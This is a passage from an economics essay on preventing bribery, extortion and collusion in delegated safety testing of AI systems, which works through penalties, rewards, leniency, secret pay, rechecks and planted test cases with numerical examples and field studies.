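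Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) observe in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that firms spend heavily on detecting employee crime, although the simplest theories predict little monitoring and large penalties. They find it most plausible that firms do this because the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and because harsh punishment damages morale.

Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) describe an extreme case in *Contracts with Inspections*, where a principal inspects a worker's effort with a tiny probability and pays a huge sum only when an inspection confirms good work. In theory, the principal captures all the value of the work at almost no inspection cost. They dismiss this scheme as trivial and of little practical use, because the worker would have to accept almost never being paid.

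In their more realistic contracts, the principal can punish a worker it catches only by withholding pay. In their example, careful work costs the worker 0.35 and always succeeds, while sloppy work costs 0.10 and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 1 to the principal. Without inspections, the principal must pay 0.50 to get careful work, and keeps 0.50. If it always inspects, at a cost of 0.10, it can pay 0.35 and keeps 0.55. If it inspects at random three times in seven, it can still pay 0.35 and keeps about 0.61. So random inspection is worthwhile even without extreme payments.

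Under limited liability, raising a penalty above what the parties can pay has no further effect. Suppose a regulator announces a penalty of 1,430 and cuts rechecks to 2 percent, but the developer and tester can lose only 50 between them. The expected penalty is then 0.7, compared with a gain of 20. The regulator would have been better off with a modest fine and frequent rechecks.

Very large penalties also give honest firms more to fear from errors. If the parties could pay the 1,430, false alarms would lead to penalties for only one honest pass in a thousand. But a firm that reported 100 passes a year would have almost a 10 percent chance each year of a wrongful penalty, which could bankrupt it. Polinsky and Shavell note that lower fines may be better when people dislike risk. They add that nobody pays high fines if the fines stop corruption completely. But when rechecks make mistakes, some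 honest firms would still have to pay.

They also mention marginal deterrence, the need to give people a reason to choose the less harmful of two offences. If a tester faces the maximum penalty for overlooking a minor defect, it risks no further penalty by hiding a dangerous one.

*Bribery of the overseer.* Once a recheck has exposed a false pass, the developer and tester will pay up to S to keep the overseer quiet, so a larger penalty allows a larger bribe. If S is 143 and the overseer accepts half of it, about 71, the expected cost of a false pass falls from 20 to 10, and bribing the tester becomes profitable again. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this problem by assuming that whoever looks for bribery cannot be bribed. Frequent rechecks with a smaller penalty reduce the amount the developer and tester would pay the overseer each time.

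Higher penalties also make extortion more profitable. An overseer could threaten an honest tester with a false finding, and with S at 143, the tester and developer would together pay up to 143 to avoid it. The threat is credible if rechecks are known to be wrong sometimes, because a deliberate false alarm looks like an accidental one.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, extortion weakens deterrence because innocent people pay too. In their example, the fine is $10,000 and offenders have an 11 percent chance of being caught. With honest inspectors, people break the rule only if they gain more than $1,100 from it. If inspectors take bribes equal to 70 percent of the fine, the threshold falls to $770. If they also extort money from some innocent people, it falls to $539.

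Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should punish false accusations as heavily as possible but should not punish extortion itself, because an inspector who is afraid to extort money from an innocent person will report that person instead, leaving them worse off. They acknowledge that this may fail if framing someone takes effort, or if victims cannot tell an empty threat from a real one. The first exception could apply to AI testing, where a convincing false fail might require fabricated test records.

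### Penalties too small to stop every bribe

Penalties can be useful even if they do not satisfy the no-bribery condition. When Polinsky and Shavell allow the state to spend money on detecting corruption, the best policy in their example exposes only 10 percent of bribes, and offenders continue to pay them. But the gain needed to make breaking the rule worthwhile rises from $539 to $935, because offenders pay larger bribes and sometimes a penalty as well.

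In the running example, the same effect helps deter developers from submitting unsafe systems. Suppose every tester will take a bribe that splits the gain equally. Without penalties, a developer whose system fails pays 10 for a pass worth 20 and keeps 10. With q at 14 percent and S at 100, it keeps 3. A developer who knows its system is unsafe has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, so its expected gain from submitting falls from 11 to 4.7. The testing fee needed to deter it falls by the same amount, even though every tester is still corrupt.

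A penalty too small to stop bribery can also do harm. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and chooses how hard to look. They show that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. An inspector who hopes for bribes has a reason to search for violations, and a penalty that makes bribes less profitable can weaken that reason without providing another. Mookherjee and Png consider bribery an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and argue that society should eliminate it.

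The two models give different results because Polinsky and Shavell assume the state can pay for a given chance of catching offenders, while Mookherjee and Png let the inspector choose how much effort to make. Moderate penalties are therefore safer when the principal can verify that the tester did the work. When it can't, the principal needs to set penalties high enough to stop bribery and reward the tester's effort in some other way.

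### When the overseer decides case by case

These calculations all assume that the overseer carries out the rechecks it has announced. Suppose instead that it considers each pass and rechecks only if this seems worth the cost. A recheck costs 2 and has a 70 percent chance of exposing a bribed pass, and each exposure is worth 40 to the overseer.

If a share x of passes are bribed, a recheck brings the overseer an average of 0.7 × 40 × x. This covers the cost only if x is at least

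2 / (0.7 × 40) ≈ 7%

In equilibrium, 7 percent of passes are bribed, and the overseer rechecks just often enough to make a bribe break even. If fewer passes were bribed, the overseer would stop rechecking, and bribery would become safe and therefore more common. If more were bribed, the overseer would recheck every pass, and bribery would become unprofitable and therefore less common whenever S is above 29.

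The penalty S does not appear in this formula. If S doubles from 143 to 286, the overseer needs to recheck 10 percent of passes instead of 20 percent to keep bribes at break-even, but the share of bribed passes stays at 7 percent.

The principal can be worse off with the higher penalty. Rechecks expose 40 percent of bribed passes if the penalty S is 50, but only 14 percent if S is 143. If rechecks take place before release, more unsafe systems get through with the higher penalty.

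At seven percent, bribes turn about 17 percent of fails into passes, which is more than the 14 percent at which reports in the running example lost all their value. Without commitment, the few rechecks that remain would have to catch enough bribed passes to make up the difference.

Bribery falls if rechecks become cheaper or more accurate, or if the overseer values each exposure more. If a recheck cost 0.5, under 2 percent of passes would be bribed. If the overseer valued each exposure at 100, the harm an unsafe release does to the principal, the share would fall to about 3 percent. The reports would then be worth about 1.9 per system before subtracting the cost of rechecks.

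Letting the overseer keep the fines would make each exposure more valuable to it, but it might then avoid intensive monitoring. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes this problem for an enforcer paid per detection, which would lose revenue if deterrence were strong.

### What a committed overseer can achieve

If S is 143, an overseer committed to rechecking slightly more than 20 percent of passes would make bribery unprofitable, at a cost of about 0.28 per system. The overseer would have to keep paying for rechecks even when they found no bribes.

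Das and colleagues study how to design such a commitment. An agency pays benefits according to what people claim and announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. It assumes claimants will settle into whichever stable pattern of reporting is worst for the agency. In one example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone can claim the larger sum. An audited liar pays a penalty of 4. Someone entitled to 1 gains nothing from lying once the agency audits a quarter of the larger claims.

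At a rate of exactly a quarter, though, honesty and lying are equally attractive. If everyone entitled to 1 chooses to lie, the agency's payoff is only 0.25 per applicant. At a rate just above a quarter, everyone tells the truth and the payoff is close to 1.875. An overseer should therefore aim a little above the break-even rate, especially if it has only a rough estimate of what developers gain.

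If claims come in several sizes, the agency does best to audit the larger ones more often, so that no lie is much more attractive than another. Das and colleagues also show that a fixed, published audit schedule works as well as one the agency adjusts after seeing the claims, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments.

A limited budget can also fail to deter lying when many applicants lie at once, because the same number of audits then covers a smaller share of claims. If all 1,000 applicants in the example are honest, only 500 claim the larger payment, and 125 audits cover a quarter of them. If everyone claims it, 125 audits cover only an eighth, and lying becomes profitable. To rule this out, the agency needs a budget for more than 250 audits, even though about half of it would go unused if all applicants were honest.

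The same thing can happen with testers. Suppose S is 50 and the overseer can do 450 rechecks per 1,000 systems tested. If testers are honest, 695 systems pass and the overseer can recheck 65 percent of them, which makes bribery unprofitable. If testers sell passes to everyone who fails, all 1,000 systems pass and the overseer can recheck only 45 percent, so bribery is profitable. Either situation can sustain itself. The overseer needs capacity for more than 571 rechecks per 1,000 systems to rule out the corrupt situation.

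These results come from a simpler setting than delegated testing. In the model of Das and colleagues, people report on themselves and an audit always exposes a lie, so there is no tester to bribe and there are no false alarms.

### What happened when audits became certain in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested the effect of more audits on village road projects in Indonesia. Each of the 608 villages was about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically on a budget of about $8,800. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4 percent. After the villages received their allocations, but before building began, 283 of them learned that the government was certain to audit their project. Olken assigned the audits at random by subdistrict, partly because news of an audit might affect neighbouring villages.

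To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimates with what each village said it had spent, and built test roads to allow for normal losses of material.

On average, 24 percent of the reported spending was missing. Raising the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 percent reduced this share by about 8 percentage points, and Olken found that the gain exceeded the cost of the audits. The reduction was also evidence against the fear that officials would bribe the auditors and carry on as before.

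Almost 20 percent of spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors checked every project in these villages, but most of their findings concerned procedures and could not have proved a crime. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was having the findings read out at a village meeting. In the no-bribery condition, an audit rate of 100 percent can therefore correspond to a detection probability far below 100 percent and a small penalty.

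Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure reduced missing spending by a statistically significant amount on average. Invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but had no effect on missing materials.

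Audited officials gave more project jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one kind of favouritism with another. *Distortion by Audit* reports a related effect in Chile, where audits discouraged public bodies from buying through auctions. Auctions had more steps for auditors to examine, so they drew more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and led to twice as many detected infractions. Officials could avoid some of this scrutiny by using direct contracts, which were less transparent. An overseer who checks only the tests that a tester reports could similarly encourage the tester to run fewer tests.

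### Wages and audits in Buenos Aires hospitals

*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) studied the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997. It used these prices as a sign of corruption because the supplies were standardised, so differences in quality could not explain why one hospital paid more than another. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose again but stayed 10 percent below their level before the crackdown.

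In the first months, when officials could expect the most intense auditing, higher wages made no difference to the prices hospitals paid. Later, when auditing was at an intermediate level, hospitals with better-paid officials paid lower prices. Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimate that prices were more than 2 percent lower where pay was 10 percent higher.

They consider this consistent with Becker and Stigler's theory, and the no-bribery condition shows why. Extra pay makes the most difference when the probability of detection is intermediate. If detection is almost certain, the threat of losing even an ordinary job may be enough to deter bribery, while no realistic salary is enough if detection is very unlikely.

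The study is weaker evidence than Olken's experiment, because nobody assigned audits or wages at random and other changes during those two years could have affected prices. But a general fall in prices would not by itself explain why wages mattered only in the later phase.

U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, a brief from an anti-corruption research centre, offers a reason for the rebound. The authorities collected and circulated the prices that hospitals paid, which seemed to restrain prices at first. But in the last five months, both the average price and the spread between hospitals increased, apparently because purchasing officers had noticed that high prices had no consequences. Savedoff's *Pay for honesty* similarly concludes from several studies of Latin American hospitals that raising wages is unlikely to reduce corruption without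 monitoring and a real chance of a penalty.

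## Can the tester's pay be designed to defeat secret deals?

Penalties deter a bribe only if someone might later discover it. A principal can also reward the tester for reporting the faults that a developer would pay to hide. Most of the theory of such rewards goes back to Tirole's three-party model of 1986.

### Outbidding the developer

When the model is applied to testing, the principal first sets the tester's pay for each possible report. The tester then examines the system and either finds proof of a fault or finds nothing conclusive. The developer knows the result, and the two can make a secret deal before the tester reports. The tester can hand over any proof or claim to have found nothing, but cannot invent proof. Khalil and colleagues compare this to a policeman with a drunk driver's blood sample, who can ignore the sample but cannot create one.

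Suppose a pass is worth 20 to the developer. The developer will then pay the tester up to 20 to hide a fault, and a tester on a flat fee gains by accepting. If the principal offers a reward of 20 or slightly more for proof of a fault, no bribe the developer is willing to pay would leave the tester better off, so the tester hands over the proof.

The developer pays no bribe in this outcome, but the principal has to pay the reward each time the tester finds a fault. By contrast, nobody has to pay a fine if it deters every bribe.

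### What the reward costs

In the running example, 30 percent of systems are unsafe and the test fails 90 percent of those, so 27 percent of all tests fail an unsafe system. Suppose for now that each of these failures comes with proof that someone else can confirm. A reward of 20 for each one costs an average of 0.27 × 20 = 5.4 per test. That is more than the 3.65 an honest report is worth, so the principal would do better to refuse every system without testing it.

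The cost of the rewards depends on how many unsafe systems developers submit. If only 10 percent of submitted systems were unsafe, the rewards would cost 1.8 per test and honest reports would be worth 7.55. A testing fee that keeps developers of unsafe systems away therefore also saves money on rewards.

The principal can offer a smaller reward if bribes are worth less to the tester than they cost the developer. For example, a job offered as a bribe may cost the developer 20 but be worth only 10 to the tester. If hiding any bribe uses up half its value, a reward of 10 is enough and costs 2.7 per test. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) explains such losses by the supervisor's dislike of risk and concludes that they vary with the stakes. A principal should therefore not assume that a large bribe loses the same share of its value as a small one.

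The principal can also recover the rewards by charging the tester an upfront fee, as Becker and Stigler proposed for enforcers. A tester who expects 5.4 in rewards per test would pay up to 5.4 for the job, which in theory reduces the net cost to zero. But the tester would lose 5.4 on 73 percent of tests and gain 14.6 on the rest. A firm that did ten tests a year would have a 4 percent chance of finding no unsafe system and losing 54. Limited liability rules out a charge this large for a small firm. If the firm can pay only 2 per test upfront, the net cost is 3.4, which leaves the principal with almost nothing.

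Penalties reduce the reward needed to prevent bribery. Under the no-bribery condition, the reward has to cover only the part of the developer's gain that the expected penalty does not. If the developer and tester could lose a combined 100 and the detection probability is 14 percent, the expected penalty is 14, and a reward of 6 is enough. The table compares the options, with rechecks costing 2 each as before.

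| Arrangement | Reward for a proven fault | Cost per test | What remains of 3.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 20 | 5.40 | −1.75 |
| Reward, with half of any bribe lost | 10 | 2.70 | 0.95 |
| Reward, with an upfront charge of 2 | 20 | 3.40 | 0.25 |
| Penalties of 100, 20% of passes rechecked | 6 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| Penalties of 100, 29% of passes rechecked | 0 | 0.40 | 3.25 |
| Penalties of 20, all passes rechecked | 6 | 3.01 | 0.64 |

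When the parties have enough to lose, extra rechecks are much cheaper than rewards. Rewards are most useful when penalties are too small for rechecks to work alone. With penalties of 20, neither is enough by itself, but using both leaves the principal 0.64 ahead.

Fining the developer for failing the test makes the reward more expensive, because the developer will offer a larger bribe to avoid the fine, just as it would to avoid forfeiting a deposit. With a fine of 10, the reward would have to rise to 30, at a cost of 8.1 per test. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) describe the same effect in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, where shareholders rely on an auditor to check a manager. They find that maximum deterrence is undesirable even when punishments have no upper limit.

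So far the developer and tester have made their deal after the test, but they could also agree beforehand that the tester will not look. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. In the running example, suppose a careful test costs the tester 1. By not looking at an unsafe system, the tester gives up an expected reward of 18 and saves 1, while the developer gains 18. Together they gain only 1, and raising the reward from 20 to about 21 removes that gain.

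A developer and tester who make a deal in advance can also exploit the reward. They submit a worthless system, report its faults and share the reward, which averages 18 per system. Fining the developer for each fail would not help, because the developer would then offer larger bribes, and the reward would have to rise by as much as the fine to exceed them. A testing fee of 18 would stop the scheme but take nearly all of a safe developer's profit. Assigning the tester only after the developer has submitted its system is cheaper and gives the two less chance to plan.

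### Looking only for contracts without bribes

Tirole's approach also led to a general result, the *collusion-proofness principle*. It holds that if a principal can reach an outcome by letting the other two parties bribe each other, the principal can also reach it with a contract that gives them no reason to bribe.

Suppose that under some contract, a tester who finds a fault takes a bribe of 12 and reports a pass. The principal could instead pay the tester 12 for reporting the fault, charge the developer 12 and release the system anyway. All three would be as well off as with the bribe. Nobody would want to use this contract, but the same substitution works for every contract that involves bribes. A principal searching for the best contract can therefore ignore contracts that involve bribes.

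The best contract without bribes may still be a poor one, as with the reward that cost more than the test was worth.

Replacing a contract that allows collusion with an equally good one that survives it is harder when the colluding parties keep secrets from each other. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies people who share a public good and each have private information. It proves a weaker form of the collusion-proofness principle, under which the principal still loses nothing by offering only contracts that survive collusion. But the threat of collusion forces the principal to accept a less efficient outcome than it could otherwise reach.

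The principle fails when the principal cannot write the replacement contract. Khalil and colleagues list models in which it is optimal to allow some bribery for this reason. In some, the principal does not know which auditors are corruptible. In others, it cannot see how hard the auditor works, or cannot commit to the contract and may renegotiate it later. The law may also prevent a regulator from setting the tester's pay or charging the developer according to the result.

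### When the tester can invent a fault

A tester that cannot invent evidence has little power to extort. It can threaten to hide proof that a system is safe, but it earns nothing by carrying out the threat. If the tester can report a fault without proof, however, paying it for each fail gives it a reason to lie. At 20 per reported fail, it would gain by failing all 1,000 systems, and the principal would pay 20 per test and have nothing to release.

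Many test results fall between these cases. If a language model gives dangerous instructions in response to a particular prompt, anyone with access to the model can rerun the prompt to check. A finding that the company's safeguards are inadequate depends more on judgement, and a second expert may honestly disagree.

Khalil and colleagues analyse a case in which evidence is hard for the supervisor to forge alone but easy with the agent's help. For example, a policeman and a driver can together replace a tainted blood sample with a clean one. To prevent this collusion, the principal has to pay the supervisor for admitting that the evidence is inconclusive. That payment makes extortion possible, because a supervisor with proof of the agent's good work can threaten to suppress it and collect the payment for an inconclusive result.

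In their model, the principal should always prevent extortion but may do best to tolerate some bribery. A bribe at least takes money from an agent who shirked, while extortion also takes money from one who did the work. They also find that extortion is less serious when the agent has good alternatives elsewhere, because the principal must then offer pay that depends less on the supervisor's report.

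The principal can pay only for fails that a recheck confirms, and deduct something for fails that it contradicts. Suppose a recheck detects 70 percent of unsafe systems, wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones and errs independently of the first test. The principal could pay 34 for each confirmed fail and deduct 3 for each contradicted one. A tester that has seen a fail then expects to earn about 20 by reporting it. A tester that has seen a pass expects to lose slightly by reporting a fail, so it has no reason to invent one.

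These payments cost about 6.1 per test, compared with 5.4 when every fault came with proof. The tester must now expect 20 after every fail, including mistaken fails of safe systems, because it cannot tell these from correct fails. Rechecking every fail adds another 0.6. The experiment in Gujarat also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, which gives a tester a reason to avoid both mistaken passes and mistaken fails.

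A developer whose safe system fails could appeal by asking for a recheck. But if the first tester was honest, a system that fails once and then passes one recheck is still about 71 percent likely to be unsafe. The principal should release the system only after four clean rechecks in a row. A safe system passes all four about 81 percent of the time.

If each recheck costs 2, a developer that appeals a false fail expects to end up about 11 worse off than if it had passed, compared with 20 if it doesn't appeal. Appeals therefore reduce the most a tester can extort from 20 to about 11, or to less than 5 if the principal refunds the cost of successful appeals. An appeal differs from test shopping because the principal sees all the results.

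Angelucci and Russo (2017), in *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports*, propose paying the bonus only when the tested party admits the fault. In their model, entrepreneurs need a permit, and officials check whether they comply with a regulation. Before the official decides on the permit, the entrepreneur can report that it doesn't comply. It is then denied the permit, though it may get a small payment in return, and the official gets a bonus larger than any bribe the entrepreneur would offer. If the entrepreneur admits nothing, the official gets the same pay for granting the permit as for refusing it.

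A compliant entrepreneur can defeat extortion by refusing to pay and admitting nothing. The official then gains nothing by denying the permit, and even a rare, weak sanction for a wrong decision is enough to make the official grant it. An entrepreneur who has broken the rule expects a refusal anyway and loses nothing by admitting it. The government need not check whether the admission is true. Angelucci and Russo compare their scheme to some British towns' contracts with private parking enforcers, which pay a bonus only for tickets drivers do not contest.

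The scheme still requires the government to pay a bonus for every admission. In the running example, this would cost about as much as Tirole's reward but would save the cost of confirmation. Angelucci and Russo accept that the scheme is worthwhile only if the harm from corruption is large compared with the bonuses. They also assume that the entrepreneur knows what the official has seen and that the official never mistakes compliance for a violation. A developer that sincerely disputes a test result would not admit a fault, which would leave the tester with only its flat pay and the fear of a sanction as reasons to stay honest.

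Most field evidence on rewards for officials comes from tax collection. Angelucci and Russo cite a study of an incentive programme for Brazilian tax collectors that found signs of less bribery. A tax debt is easier to check than a judgement about safety, so this evidence is a weak guide to how rewards would work for findings that an expert could dispute.

### Tolerating some collusion

If most testers are honest, a reward large enough to stop the corrupt ones is mostly wasted. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) studies a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To prevent collusion, the principal has to reward both kinds for refusing a bribe, although the honest ones would have refused anyway. Allowing collusion saves the rewards, but the dishonest auditors then weaken deterrence.

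In the running example, each percentage point of corrupt testers lowers the principal's payoff by about 0.27 per system, so a reward scheme that costs 2.7 per test is worthwhile only if more than about 10 percent of testers are corrupt. At 5 percent, the principal gets 2.32 by accepting some false passes and 0.95 by paying rewards. At 20 percent, reports without rewards would be worthless, but paying rewards would still give the principal 0.95. If the rewards cost 5.4 per test, the principal should never pay them.

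Kofman and Lawarree find that allowing collusion is always optimal when the punishment is high enough. A heavy punishment makes honest auditors a stronger deterrent, and it raises the bribe that a reward would have to exceed. The conclusion depends on having enough honest auditors to make the punishment a real threat. It is also harder to accept when one false pass could do far more harm than the average one.

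### Secret differences in pay

A developer that knows a tester's pay can work out the smallest bribe the tester will accept. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that a principal can save money by varying inspectors' pay at random and keeping each inspector's pay secret from the firms they inspect.

In their model, a firm decides whether to break a rule, for example by dumping waste, and an inspector sees what it did. An inspector who sends a false report loses their pay if the principal discovers it. Suppose breaking the rule is worth 20 to the firm, an inspector's report would cost it 40, and the principal discovers 14 percent of false reports. An inspector will accept any bribe larger than 14 percent of their pay. If all inspectors earn the same, each must earn 20 / 0.14, or about 143, for the smallest bribe they would accept to equal the firm's gain.

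Now suppose the principal pays half the inspectors 143 and the other half nothing, and the firm cannot tell them apart. Every inspector would accept a bribe of 20, but paying it leaves the firm no profit. Only the unpaid half would accept a tiny bribe, so a firm that offers one has a 50 percent chance of losing 40, and its expected profit is again zero. Average pay falls from 143 to 71. In the cheapest scheme, half the inspectors still earn nothing and the rest earn varying amounts up to 143, which lowers the average to about 44.

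An inspector on zero pay is an extreme simplification, but a principal can get a similar effect by mixing a few inspectors who are hard to bribe with ordinary ones. Ortner and Chassang give the example of Operation Ampscam in New York City, where police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who offered them bribes.

The scheme deters firms from breaking the rule, but a firm that has already broken it still gains by offering a small bribe, because half the inspectors will take it. In the running example, a developer already holding a failed report would likewise still offer a bribe. Secret pay would therefore help the principal only if it led developers to build safer systems or to hold back unsafe ones.

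Random pay can also backfire if inspectors already differ in ways that firms cannot see, such as how guilty they would feel about taking a bribe. Suppose the chance that an inspector accepts a bribe rises ever faster as the bribe grows, from 4 percent when it exceeds the pay at risk by 2, to 25 percent at 5 and 64 percent at 8. If all inspectors have the same pay at risk, a bribe that exceeds it by 5 succeeds 25 percent of the time. If the principal instead varies pay so that the same bribe exceeds the pay at risk by 2 for half the inspectors and by 8 for the other half, it succeeds 34 percent of the time, so equal pay is better. Random pay is better when the chance of acceptance rises quickly at first and then levels off.

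A principal rarely knows which case it faces, and it cannot tell from the total number of reported violations, because reports can fall when inspectors take more bribes or when firms break fewer rules. Ortner and Chassang suggest using existing differences in pay. The principal calculates how many violations inspectors would report under a slightly different mix of pay if firms behaved as they do now. If the number would be higher than under the current mix, a small move towards the new mix reduces violations. The principal must then wait for firms to adjust before calculating again.

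The scheme works only if testers' pay stays secret. A poorly paid tester would like to prove to the firm that a small bribe is enough, and the scheme fails if payslips or contracts provide that proof. It is also fragile when a firm deals with the same few testers every year and can learn from experience what bribes they will accept. Secret pay therefore suits a large pool of testers better than a small one.

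### Leniency for the party that reports the deal

Bribery is hard to detect partly because both sides want to hide it. A principal can divide them by promising one side immunity if it reports the other.

Basu made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* (2011), when he was chief economic adviser at India's finance ministry. It covered what he called harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund. Under Indian law at the time, both the giver and the taker faced six months to five years in prison. Basu proposed that the giver should go free, the taker should face double the fine, and a court should order the taker to return the bribe.

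Under such a law, someone who has paid the bribe and received their refund gains by turning the official in. Basu expected that people would photograph the payment or write down the banknote numbers, and that officials would foresee this and stop asking for bribes. He stressed that the immunity had to be known in advance, since a pardon afterwards would only encourage people to hope for another.

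In delegated testing, harassment bribes correspond to extortion. If a tester demands 10 to pass a safe system, the developer can pay, get the pass it deserves, then report the tester and recover the 10. This refund rule does little to prevent false passes. A developer that paid 10 for a pass worth 20 on an unsafe system would lose the pass by reporting the deal, and would get back only the 10.

Basu rejected full immunity for people who pay for something they do not deserve. He was still inclined to punish the taker more heavily, so that the giver would be more likely to cooperate, but he left the question for further analysis. When a developer bribes a tester for a false pass, it may be better to offer immunity to the tester, because a tester who already has the money loses nothing directly when the principal withdraws the pass. If the tester were also rewarded for reporting the deal, the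 developer would have reason to fear betrayal as soon as it paid.

Leniency works less well when the bribe is a future contract or job, because a tester who reports the deal gives up a payment that has not yet arrived. Basu raises the related problem that people who bribe officials regularly would lose the trust of every official they deal with if they reported a bribe. That loss could outweigh the refund. Leniency is therefore weakest against the long relationships in which Tirole expected collusion to survive.

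Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*, objected that Basu had not explained how courts would tell harassment bribes from other bribes. This is harder with a disputed test, because the developer's immunity would depend on whether its system was safe, which the test was supposed to establish. Public officials and testers could also face blackmail and false accusations. Basu suggested punishing false accusers more heavily but did not claim that this would solve the problem.

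Immunity can also weaken deterrence if a party can wait to see whether anyone investigates. Suppose that, if their deal is discovered, the tester loses 100 and the developer loses 43. If the tester could claim immunity after a recheck had begun, the total they stand to lose would fall from 143 to 43. The principal should therefore offer immunity only to those who come forward before an investigation starts.

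Economists have also studied these questions in laboratory experiments. Angelucci and Russo cite one by Wu and Abbink (2013) on reporting corruption and another by Abbink and colleagues (2014) on liability rules to deter extortion. A laboratory game can isolate the temptation to betray a partner, but it cannot reproduce a relationship worth years of income to a testing firm.

Employees of the tester or the developer may know about a bribe without having taken part in it, and they need protection from retaliation more than they need immunity. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an agent who can threaten to punish likely informants if the principal intervenes. If the principal acts only when it receives a report, every intervention reveals that someone talked, and the threat can silence everyone. They conclude that the principal must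 make its response depend less predictably on reports.

Suppose a bribed pass has a 10 percent chance of leading an employee to contact the overseer. If the overseer rechecks only reported passes, a developer whose bribed pass is rechecked knows that someone informed on it. If the overseer also rechecks 20 percent of the other passes at random, the chance that a report prompted the recheck falls to 36 percent. With 50 percent random rechecks, it falls to 18 percent, but the overseer pays for many more rechecks that no report prompted.

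## How can the tester be checked?

Penalties, rewards and offers of immunity all depend on someone finding out that a report was false. An overseer has four main ways to do this.

| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recheck | A false report about a real system | A second test of each system drawn | The tester knows which systems will be drawn, or the system changes first |
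| Planted case | Carelessness and lack of skill | Building a convincing faulty system and paying for its test | Someone tips off the tester |
| Duplicate test | Errors and lies that two testers do not share | A full second test of every system | The testers share a blind spot or agree on an answer |
| Later outcomes | Faults that show up in use, including ones no test covered | A long wait, and harm to users | Harm is rare or hard to see, and failed systems never go into use |

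### Random rechecks

A recheck examines a real system, so it can expose a pass that the tester sold as well as one given carelessly. The recheck rates worked out earlier, such as 20 percent of passes when penalties total 143, apply only if the tester cannot predict which systems the overseer will recheck. A tester who can predict this will report honestly on those systems and sell passes on the rest, where the chance of detection is zero.

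The recheck should also happen soon after the test. Suppose half the developers who bought a pass quietly repair the fault before the recheck. The detection probability then falls from 14 to 7 percent, and the penalties needed to deter a bribe worth 20 double to about 286. Changing the system after the test can also make an honest tester appear to have lied. For software, the overseer can avoid both problems by keeping a copy of the exact version the tester examined.

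Other evidence is used up in the first test. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) gives the example of drug testing in sport, where laboratories typically divide an athlete's blood or urine into an A sample and a B sample. Once a laboratory has used up the B sample, nobody can contradict its report. If that laboratory does not care about the truth, it has no reason to do the work, and its report cannot serve as a check on the laboratory that tested the A sample.

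The rechecker needs to have no stake in the result. A rival testing firm gains by discrediting a competitor, while a firm that hopes for work from the same developer gains by confirming that the system passed. The Gujarat experiment, described in a later section, also relied on rechecks.

### Planted cases

An overseer can check a tester by giving it a system whose faults the overseer already knows. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) explains the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. If she paid a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob would report one every night without counting. If she paid a flat wage, he would have no reason to count. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money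 to know which answer will earn his wage.

Rahman also works out the payments. Suppose checking costs the monitor 1 and the owner plants a fault in one case out of ten. The owner pays 10 for each planted fault the monitor reports and about 1.11 for each correct report that nothing is wrong. A monitor who always checks earns an average of 2, or 1 after the cost of checking. A monitor who gives the same answer every time without checking also earns an average of 1, so slightly higher pay would make checking worthwhile. If the owner planted a fault in one case out of a hundred, the payment for each one reported would have to be 100.

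Ann and the owner in Rahman's model know the right answer in every case. An overseer of testers knows it only for the systems it has planted, and these must include safe systems as well as unsafe ones. If they were all unsafe, a tester could fail every system it received and never be wrong about a planted one. In the running example, suppose a careful test costs the tester 1, and that 5 percent of the systems it receives are planted unsafe ones and 5 percent are planted safe ones. A penalty of about 24 for each wrong answer on a planted system then makes careful testing worthwhile. Careful testers sometimes get planted systems wrong too, and lose an average of 0.18 per test in penalties.

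Planted cases work well against laziness but poorly against bribery. A tester who works carefully and sells passes only to developers who offer money will do well on every planted system. To catch that tester, the overseer needs someone to pose as a developer and offer a bribe. Rahman cites criminological research on similar tests of police in Oakland and New York, where investigators dropped wallets of marked money near officers and set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would try to sell protection.

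The method also depends on secrecy. A real developer that agrees to submit a system with a planted fault can tell the tester about it. Rahman acknowledges that his contract does not withstand this collusion, though he notes that the parties may still choose not to share the information. Strulovici considers the method well suited to repeated tasks such as airport security, where the US authorities superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens. He adds that faking a violation must do little harm and that the principal must keep its promises and not collude with the people under test.

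### Duplicate testing

The overseer can have two testers examine the same system separately and pay them when their reports agree. In the running example, two careful testers agree about 88 percent of the time, while a tester who passes everything agrees with a careful one only 69.5 percent of the time. If careful testing costs 1, paying 5.5 for each agreement is enough to make it worthwhile, provided the other tester is also careful.

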